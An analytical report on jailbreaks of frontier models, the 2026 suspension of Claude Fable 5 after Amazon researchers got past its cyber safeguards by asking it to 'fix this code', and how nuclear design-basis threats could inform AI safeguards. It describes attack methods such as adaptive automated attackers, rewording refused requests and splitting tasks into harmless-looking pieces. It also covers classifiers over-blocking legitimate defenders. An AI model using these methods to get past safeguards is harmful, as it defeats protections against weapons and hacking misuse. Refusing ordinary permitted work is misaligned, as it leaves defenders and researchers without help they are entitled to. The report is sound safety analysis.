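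The time needed to break a model's safeguards also depends heavily on the subject of the request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) put it at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Models that anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In May 2026 the institute's red team, which Davies leads, took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If the team used a similar standard of success, the kind of protection that companies first built for biology now seems to cover hacking too.

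These times come from a small number of searches by highly skilled people. Another specialist might find a jailbreak in two hours or thirty, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer than its own experts. An organisation with salaried staff could fit a seven-hour search into one employee's working day.

### An automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

Specialists can't test thousands of different requests by hand. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used attacker models that had no safety training to send 7,826 harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. Nobody steered the individual attacks. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful.

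| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate when the attack adapts to the model's replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Success rate with one rewording and no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Success rate with fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Success rate of the adaptive attack on cybersecurity requests | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Share of attempts in the first two rows that got any reply | 91% | 56% | 76% |

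The adaptive attack could revise each request up to three times, so its success rates already reflect some repeated attempts. Slightly more than half of its successes against the two Fable models came in the first round, and few came in the third. An attacker who ran the same program for longer would probably gain much less than the formula for independent tries predicts.

Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attempts. When Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did reply, the adaptive attack succeeded at nearly the same rate, 9.7% and 10.1% respectively. Franco therefore attributes most of Fable 5's advantage against this attack to a higher refusal rate rather than greater robustness. For preventing misuse, however, a request that gets no reply is still a failed attack. The study included only harmful requests, so it can't show how many harmless ones Fable 5 would also have refused.

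Fable 5.1 did worse than the older Fable 5, especially against a single reworded request. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1. But attacks involving child-safety requests worked less often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, which a stronger attacker wouldn't explain. A developer evidently can't assume that a safeguard tested on one version will hold equally well on the next.

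The cybersecurity row is the most relevant to the intrusions Anthropic reported in 2026, all of which involved older or smaller models than Fable. Both Fable models resisted cybersecurity requests far better than Opus 4.8 did, which fits Anthropic's account of stricter cyber safeguards. The overall averages are less informative because they mix malware with insults, copyright infringement and medical advice. The highest success rate in the study was 45.6%, for requests to Fable 5.1 about psychological manipulation. None of the 55 subcategories is specifically about biological weapons, so the study doesn't test the safeguards that developers most often design for the worst case.

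### Mistakes in judging success

The success rate depends heavily on how many judges must agree. For the first two attacks in the table combined, the rate against Opus 4.8 is 10.4% if one judge is enough, 5.8% if four must agree and 1.4% if all five must. For Fable 5.1, it falls from 9.9% with one judge to 4.1% with all five. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 under the loosest rule and much better under the strictest. The judges differed widely in strictness, with the most lenient confirming 66.5% of the apparent successes they saw and the strictest 20%.

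People disagree with automated judges as well. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods with human decisions on two sets of answers. The best method agreed with people 92.3% of the time on one set and 95.2% on the other. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used test, was among the weaker ones. In a set of 330 answers, people labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. The judge's error rates imply that it counted about 85, including only 55 of those 73. Its total was less than a fifth too high, but only because the 18 successes it missed partly offset the 30 or so it counted wrongly.

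Small error rates matter more when real successes are rare. The best method in Mu's comparison wrongly counted 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. If attacks on a model truly succeed 1% of the time, a judge with the same error rate would report a success rate of nearly 5%, and about four in five of the reported successes would be false. The distortion should be smaller in practice, because Mu's set left out plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. The answers in the set also came from an older model, GPT-4o mini. Still, a reported rate of 1 or 2% may consist largely of judging errors unless someone has checked the successes by hand.

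Automated judges can also miss successes. Franco read a sample of answers that all five judges had rated harmful, and roughly a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational note, then supplied the harmful content. A judge that looked only at the opening would have missed them. Franco's panel rated only answers that a faster program had already flagged, so it couldn't catch any successes that program had missed.

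Even when a grader correctly finds that the model broke its rules, the attacker may not have gotten useful help. Mu's comparison counts a partly successful answer as a success in one of its two sets. The UK institute comes closer to measuring harm because it requires accurate answers, but it warns that its results don't capture whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it. If a weapon required fifty answers and each had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance of getting all fifty right would be about 0.5%. A trained scientist would notice more of the mistakes than a novice, so the same jailbreak is more useful to the scientist, and an attack success rate doesn't measure that difference.

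### Harder for people, cheaper for programs

Attacks on the best-defended systems now take more expert hours, but automation is reducing the human work that an attack requires. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what a universal jailbreak costs. The researchers started with 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, and had a program combine them at random. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that experts had helped to choose. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology or hacking.

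| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and is a statistical lower limit, because the researchers found no jailbreak whose cost they could calculate. Zero successes in 1,000 random tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 of them could work on Fable 5 without the test having found one. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, the most effective kind in Franco's study.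 The result therefore shows that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist a cheap, random search through known methods, but it doesn't show how much a more sophisticated attacker would have to spend to break them.

Even with automation, expert guidance raised the share of combinations that were universal from 6.3% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the experts' advantage was mostly in exploiting weaknesses that the random search had also found, so an attacker with the right software doesn't need experts against a poorly defended model.

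If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, the seven hours that the UK institute's expert spent would cost $1,400, a tenth of the minimum for a random search against Fable 5. The $58 for Grok 4.5 would buy about 17 minutes of expert time. This comparison is rough because the two studies tested different models and used different definitions of success, but it suggests that a skilled person was still the cheaper way to attack a strong safeguard, while a program was good enough against a weak one.

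In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once experts have built such a tool, each further jailbreak may need much less of their time. The rising number of expert hours recorded so far would then be a poor guide to how much effort an attack takes, because those hours were spent by people working mainly by hand.

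Developers can also automate attacks on their own models before release and fix the weaknesses they find. Timm and colleagues argue that weaknesses that are easy to find this way are also easy to fix. OpenAI trained an automated attacker because existing red-teaming methods did not scale and the usual tests no longer challenged its latest models, according to its *GPT-Red* (2026).

In November 2026, an attempt on Gray Swan's test of safeguards against help with biological weapons still had a 2.9% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking Astra at least once in 24 attempts. One break would still fall far short of the complete and accurate help that a weapon would require.

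### How real attackers differ

Red-teamers have permission to attack a model, so they can send a thousand obviously hostile messages without risking an account ban or a police investigation. They often get better feedback as well. Participants in the contest on hidden instructions saw the whole conversation and knew which action the agent had to take for the attack to succeed. A real attacker would have to discover much of this first. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this type.

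Bans make repeated attempts less effective. If each try has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account banned (both figures are invented), someone with one account has only about a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned. With 16 accounts, the chance rises to about 95%, assuming the developer doesn't connect the accounts or fix the weakness in the meantime. Bans should therefore work well against a person who has one account and is afraid to open another, but poorly against a reseller's customer.

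Some real attackers have far more patience than any contest requires. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests. At that volume, the success rate of a single attempt mattered very little, and a low rate may delay such an attacker by only a day.

Prizes may also be too small to attract the best attackers. The 464 contestants competed for a total of $40,000, whereas ransom demands in the 2025 extortion campaign started at $75,000. Someone with a reliable jailbreak for a leading model might earn more by selling access to it than by revealing it in a contest, although contests also offer lawful work and a reputation.

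At the other extreme, about half of the British chatbot users who had tried to get around a refusal had tried only once. The success rate of a single attempt is a fairly good estimate of how often these users succeed, if they write their own prompt.

Even people who sign up to attack a model often stop before they have to. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in September 2025 that carried no risk of arrest. Of the 504 people who registered, only 217 took part. About 98% of participants solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. That is roughly 74 people, or 15% of those who had registered.

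## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model, three days after its release because red-team researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of its safeguards. Anthropic responded to the order by taking the model offline worldwide for nearly three weeks. The people involved disagreed mainly about how much the finding mattered, and that depends on which attackers the safeguards were meant to stop.

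### The launch on June 9

Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one of these classifiers blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8.

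Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block an unusually wide band of requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Anthropic explains that many jailbreaks get only slightly past the point where blocking begins, so the attacker obtains something that probably wasn't dangerous. A more serious jailbreak reaches one particular harmful behaviour, and the most serious are universal.

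The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between users. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology at launch, so a biology student might have triggered a fallback in most sessions, while a novelist might never have triggered one.

Before launch, outside bounty hunters spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. One partner sent it single harmful requests about hacking, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. Anthropic said at launch that preventing all such jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. To help catch them, it required business customers to let it keep their data for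 30 days.

One safeguard restricted the use of Fable 5 for developing other frontier language models, and at first it didn't tell users when it had intervened. Anthropic's explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026), was that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. After users objected, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. It told Fortune (2026) that its work on the classifiers might cause more false positives for users. A safeguard that still works when attackers can study it, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, may have to block more honest users.

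### The first jailbreak claim

Shortly after the launch, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 by using several AI agents to write prompts. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives.

Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also said that Pliny had gotten the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly every language model and does not switch off the separate classifiers.

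This reply is plausible, because anyone who triggers a fallback gets an answer from a different model and could mistake it for Fable's. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it defined a jailbreak much more narrowly than many people would, which made it less likely to have to admit to one. Under its definition, a jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and also give meaningful help with something like a weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

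### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

The researchers at Amazon used a much simpler method. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read their paper at Anthropic's request, describes the method in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source programs with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review the code for security issues. It refused, but when they then asked it to "fix this code", it did. They took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test whether the fixes work.

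Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials that had been arranged for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

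Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). A source at Anthropic said that in a 1 p.m. call the company was told to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, but was given no details of the threat.

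The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, even inside the United States and even if the person worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

### The government's reasons

In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). NewsTimes (2026) noted that he did not explain why the risk made the restrictions necessary. About a week later, the government had still given no official explanation, according to a page from the Office of Rep. Liccardo about lawmakers' demands for one.

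In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. He did not say what the evaluation had found.

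That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, both before and after Anthropic improved them, and considered them extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached this view only after the order. Or officials may have been more concerned about the underlying model than about its safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. If the underlying model is that dangerous, even a small hole in its safeguards is alarming.

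The government was therefore designing for something close to the worst case, a state intelligence service. It had some basis for this, because Anthropic already blocked access from adversary countries, but Chinese AI companies had got around such blocks with thousands of fraudulent accounts. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), agrees that public evidence supported the concern, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. It also notes that the bureau had previously treated remote use of software as outside export law. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

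A nationality rule doesn't work well against this attacker either. It would stop a Canadian engineer who registers honestly, but probably not an intelligence officer using a stolen American account. The method that prompted the order took three ordinary words, so the finding showed very little about how well the safeguards would resist an attack by a state.

Amazon's finding may not have been the only cause. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Anthropic had also approved about 50 more organisations for access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied any connection with the military dispute, but if the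 other reports are right, a minor jailbreak may have led to the suspension only because some officials already wanted to act.

In a June 26 letter, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who had access. Lutnick also mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards, but gave no details (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. According to Sobhan (*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The government kept the right to bring the controls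 back.

### Whether the bypass was a warning

Anthropic mainly argued that an attacker who used this method on Fable 5 would have gained nothing that a less guarded model couldn't provide. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described the flaws found in the demonstration it had reviewed as minor, already known, and ones that other public models could find without any bypass. On June 30 Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

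Moussouris goes further and says that the researchers did not bypass anything. Defenders find a flaw, fix it and test the fix every day, and they need a model that will help with all three. She expected that any attempt to block the request would make the model worse for defence. Anthropic itself had asked for her opinion, but she has also advised the Commerce Department and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws.

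Still, the comparison with weaker models covered only known flaws and ones the researchers had planted, so it can't show whether "fix this code" would also make Fable 5 reveal flaws that only it could find. A better test would use the same request on code containing flaws that Mythos 5 found and other models missed. Anthropic's account of the episode doesn't mention such a test.

The distinction between fixing and attacking is also less clear than Moussouris suggests. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker can sometimes work out an exploit from a security patch. Anyone can download an open-source program and ask a model to fix it, and the fixes then show the weaknesses in every copy that hasn't been updated. Fable 5 refused to list the security issues but agreed to fix them, which reveals much of the same information. The safeguard evidently depended more on how the researchers phrased the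 request than on what the answer would reveal, as in Shen and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5.

A minor bypass soon after launch is weaker evidence of a poor safeguard than critics may suggest, even after thousands of hours of testing, because a new model attracts many people who try to break it. Suppose 1,000 skilled people try to get past a strong safeguard in its first week, and each has a 0.5% chance of finding a minor bypass. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 99%. If the safeguard is ten times weaker, so that each person has a 5% chance, at least one success is practically certain. One minor bypass therefore barely helps to distinguish the two safeguards. The number of people who find one would be more informative (about five in the first case and fifty in the second), and so would the seriousness of what they find.

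On the evidence published so far, Anthropic seems right that the finding was minor and didn't justify withdrawing the model. The critics have a better case about how Anthropic reacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Checking the method on harder code would have been a reasonable precaution. However, officials reportedly also wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no current model has. As Anthropic pointed out, a developer held to that standard couldn't release anything.

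### The proposed severity scale

Part of the problem was that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get a provisional level.

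| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or makes experts much faster |
| Breadth | The method works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

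Capability gain comes first. If it scores zero, reviewers stop there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. In two of its imagined cases, someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find the flaw, which by assumption no other tool can do. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak is severe. In a third case, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find the same flaw. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak gives the attacker no added capability and is rated CJS-0.

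Under this method, Amazon's finding would presumably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right, even though three everyday words are very easy to discover. People would then argue about which other tools count for comparison and who gets to test them. A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in finding a weaker model that can do what the jailbroken model did.

The grade also depends on other companies' safeguards. If a competitor releases a capable model with poor safeguards, similar jailbreaks of Fable are graded as less severe. This makes sense if the aim is to measure uplift, but if every company reasoned this way, safeguards across the industry could weaken towards those of the least guarded capable model.

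Reviewers can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has already uncovered a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't fix the weakness soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. This rule prevents a developer from adding up the scores and then justifying a lower level, but it doesn't prevent the developer from scoring the capability gain too low.

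A jailbreak's low discoverability score may also become outdated, because secret methods can leak, as the Discord group's did. Reviewers would need to grade the jailbreak again once it spreads.

Outside critics disagree with the premises behind such a scale. The official who told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above must go through the administration cares more about the power of the underlying model than the severity of a particular jailbreak. Moussouris objects to blocking the request at all, so a low grade would satisfy her only if the developer then left the model alone. Anthropic said the method exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities, but it still trained a new classifier to block the method, working closely with the government that had ordered the restrictions.

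### Reporting a jailbreak after June

Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security weaknesses, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promises to begin temporary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It has also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and let officials test the safeguards it builds in response.

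These channels should make it less likely that a cabinet member hears about a jailbreak before anyone has assessed it. They don't remove the incentives the suspension created. Researchers now know that a report can lead to a product being taken off the market, which might make some of them reluctant to tell the government about a minor finding. A competitor might also be tempted to exaggerate one.

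### What the extra caution cost

The new classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles requests reworded to evade it. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more requests that are harmless during ordinary coding and debugging, but didn't say how many. Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and leave flaws in place for others to find.

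Anthropic loosened Fable's safeguards twice over the next two months. It described the effect on honest users in percentages, but those figures don't measure how much more harm might get through. Suppose a classifier checks a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and blocks 99 of the harmful ones along with 50,000 harmless ones. A new version blocks only 20,000 harmless requests, or 60% fewer. That figure would be the same whether the new version stopped 99 harmful requests or 80. A developer can reduce false positives by training a classifier that distinguishes requests better, by raising the threshold for blocking, or by deciding to allow something it used to block. Only the first lets through nothing that the developer previously meant to stop.

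### Biology in August

On August 7, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its testing. Users could now get Fable's help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, so professional biologists gained little.

Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts, retrained it and checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic did not publish how often the old and new classifiers missed such requests, so outsiders can't tell whether the new one is more accurate or just triggers less often.

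Anthropic had always described the near-total block as temporary, and the change was not a response to evidence that attackers were weaker than expected. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic blocked almost everything at first and narrowed the block later. Many of the false positives in June and July therefore resulted from the earlier launch as much as from a demanding design target.

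By August, blocked biology requests went to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which made the fallback less of a nuisance. The change may also have made the safeguard less protective, because Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application.

### Cybersecurity in September

Fable 5.1 came out on September 1. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic says that the new cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and elsewhere that Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, because an intervention can also be a correct block. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code. It still isn't allowed to write exploits for those flaws, or to search programs whose source code isn't available, which attackers do more often than defenders.

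Less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic let every user of a more capable model do much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a trick to do. Moussouris had argued for roughly this in June. Anthropic's decision suggests that blocking the request had limited value, unless the other safeguards had improved a lot in the meantime.

Anthropic published more evidence for this change than for the one in biology. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers flagged essentially all of a set of harmful cyber requests. In a separate test, an automated attacker could make 400 calls to the model and go back to try another approach whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5.1 withstood this about as well as Fable 5 had. Franco's automated attack also showed only a small difference between the two models on cybersecurity requests.

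Outside testers also had limited success. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known flaws and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged one to be permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into harmless-looking pieces, much as the Chinese espionage group did in 2025. Four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, each time because a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well alone, but doesn't report testing this. Another company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon.

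None of these results measures how often the classifier misses harm in real use. Anthropic chose the harmful requests in its test set, and a classifier that catches practically all of them could still get somewhat worse on other requests without the test showing it. A developer could get closer to the real rate by reviewing a sample of the conversations its classifier allowed. But if one session in 100,000 were harmful, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 random sessions for a 95% chance of finding one. Checking sessions that had looked suspicious would be more efficient. Fable 5.1 already screens all traffic with a fast first check and passes anything related to hacking to a second classifier, so Anthropic could focus on requests that the first check flagged and the second allowed.

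Neither announcement cites the lack of detected cyber misuse on Fable as a reason for loosening the safeguards. Leaving it out was sensible, because a lack of detected misuse proves little.

Anthropic also relaxed the 30-day storage rule, which it had introduced to catch attacks spread over many requests. It is building a system in which business customers store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without any data storage. The classifiers still check their requests in real time, but Anthropic can't search past conversations for patterns it missed. Customers of the chikungunya researchers' platform had exploited a similar arrangement, so the safety of this exception depends heavily on how well Anthropic vets the companies that get it.

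## How nuclear security and software patching choose their attacker

When the US government restricted Fable 5, neither side could point to an agreed description of the attacker its safeguards had to stop. Nuclear regulators have written such descriptions for decades, although attacks on nuclear plants are rare. People who fix software flaws face attacks every day and decide what to defend against mainly by counting those attacks. Both groups work from incomplete evidence, and AI developers could borrow from either approach.

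### The attacker nuclear plants must withstand

A design basis threat (DBT) is a written description of the attackers a nuclear site must be able to withstand. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, has set DBTs in its regulations since 1979. One covers sabotage that would release radiation, and another covers theft of material that could be used in a weapon.

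The exact number of attackers and their weapons are secret, but the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, describes them in general terms. According to its *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, plants must prepare for sabotage by a well-trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives, possibly helped by an insider. An insider would know the site's defences, so the description comes close to Kerckhoffs's principle despite the secrecy.

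The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes nuclear safety and security, lets each country choose which attacker to defend against. It added the design basis threat (DBT) to its recommendations in 1999, according to its *Development, Use and Maintenance of Threat Assessment and Design Basis Threat* (2016). Its current guidance, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), isn't binding. A government assesses the threats to its nuclear sites, turns the assessment into a DBT or a similar statement, and keeps that statement up to date. Operators then design their protection around it.

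The US process is unusually well documented because the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined it. According to its report *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gathers no intelligence of its own. The NRC's threat specialists read reports from the intelligence agencies to find weapons and tactics that terrorists have used. They drop anything that only a foreign army would be likely to use. For each remaining weapon or tactic, they consider how often terrorists have used it, how easy it is to get, whether it was used in a stable country or a war zone, and whether the target was as well guarded as a nuclear plant. The five commissioners then vote on the specialists' recommendations.

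Al Qaeda had considered nuclear plants in its original plan for September 11, but officials knew of no specific plan to attack one at the time of GAO's review. With so little direct evidence, the specialists reasoned from other attacks. They set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells worldwide. They rejected a larger number because a bigger group would be more likely to get caught before it could strike. The result is an estimate of the strongest plausible attacker, with reasons that others can check and dispute.

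The NRC tests the result with mock attacks. A professional team, limited to the numbers and weapons in the DBT, tries to reach and destroy or disable vital equipment, and the guards have to prevent that damage. GAO watched three of these exercises and found that the guards in one may have learned about the scenario beforehand. Even so, the test has a clear standard for success, which the AI companies' frameworks lack.

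### What changed after 2001, and what the state kept

The NRC first expanded the DBT to include a vehicle bomb after the truck bombing of the World Trade Center and a driver's intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. In April 2003, after the September 11 attacks, it increased the number of attackers, the range of weapons and the size of the bomb. World Nuclear News reported that a later update added attacks over the internet and made explicit that attackers may be willing to die.

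The Nuclear Regulatory Commission left air attack out of the design basis threat even after the September 11 attacks. It reasoned that a private guard force can't reasonably be expected to stop every threat, and that defending against aircraft is mainly the federal government's job. Plants only have to prepare to limit the damage. An older rule, from 1967, also excuses them from defending against an "enemy of the United States". Commission officials told the Government Accountability Office that the rule was written with a Cuban attack on a Florida plant in mind.

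The design basis threat makes the operator responsible for attackers up to a stated strength and the state responsible for stronger ones. It was never meant to describe the worst possible attack. AI has no such division of responsibility. In June 2026 the government cited Chinese and Russian military intelligence, the kind of attacker that nuclear rules leave to the state, as a reason for restricting Fable 5.

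The choice of attacker also depends on how severe the harm would be. The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons sites, plans for a stronger attacker at sites that store weapons than at sites where the main danger is sabotage. Its officials told GAO that the theft or detonation of a weapon would be "orders of magnitude" worse.

### Whether cost shaped the description

In January 2003 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent a draft of the new design basis threat (DBT) to the nuclear industry and others for comment. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) objected to the size of the vehicle bomb and to several weapons. It estimated that defending against one of those weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million initially, plus up to $2 million a year. The initial cost across the country's 65 sites would have been as much as $455 million. By comparison, the industry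 put its total spending on security improvements since September 2001 at just over $1.2 billion.

The NRC's specialists then removed some of the weapons and cut the bomb to the size NEI had proposed. The commissioners removed two more weapons against the specialists' advice. Investigators had found one of the two in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other had appeared in captured terrorist training videos.

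NRC officials said the specialists made their changes because of further study of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable. In its reply to GAO, the NRC said it had deliberately asked for comments while the analysis was still under way because it needed to improve security quickly. GAO said the process made it appear that the industry had dictated the changes, but did not conclude that it had. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further, telling Congress that the GAO report detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence".

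Cost clearly had some influence. One commissioner told GAO that he supported including one of the weapons because he considered the defence affordable. Weighing cost is reasonable, since a regulator that ignored it could never stop adding guards. But when cost is mixed into the description of the attacker, a later reader of the DBT can't tell whether a weapon is missing because terrorists are unlikely to have it or because stopping it would be expensive. GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments, and that the commissioners state their criteria for what a private guard force can reasonably handle. The NRC said it would separate the two steps in future, but its officials argued that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion.

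This problem is worse for AI companies because the same company assesses the threat, pays for the safeguard and loses any customers the safeguard annoys. OpenAI reportedly lowered GPT-5's biological risk rating while its executives were worried about refusing health researchers. Outsiders can't tell how much the decision reflected the assessed risk and how much it reflected that worry.

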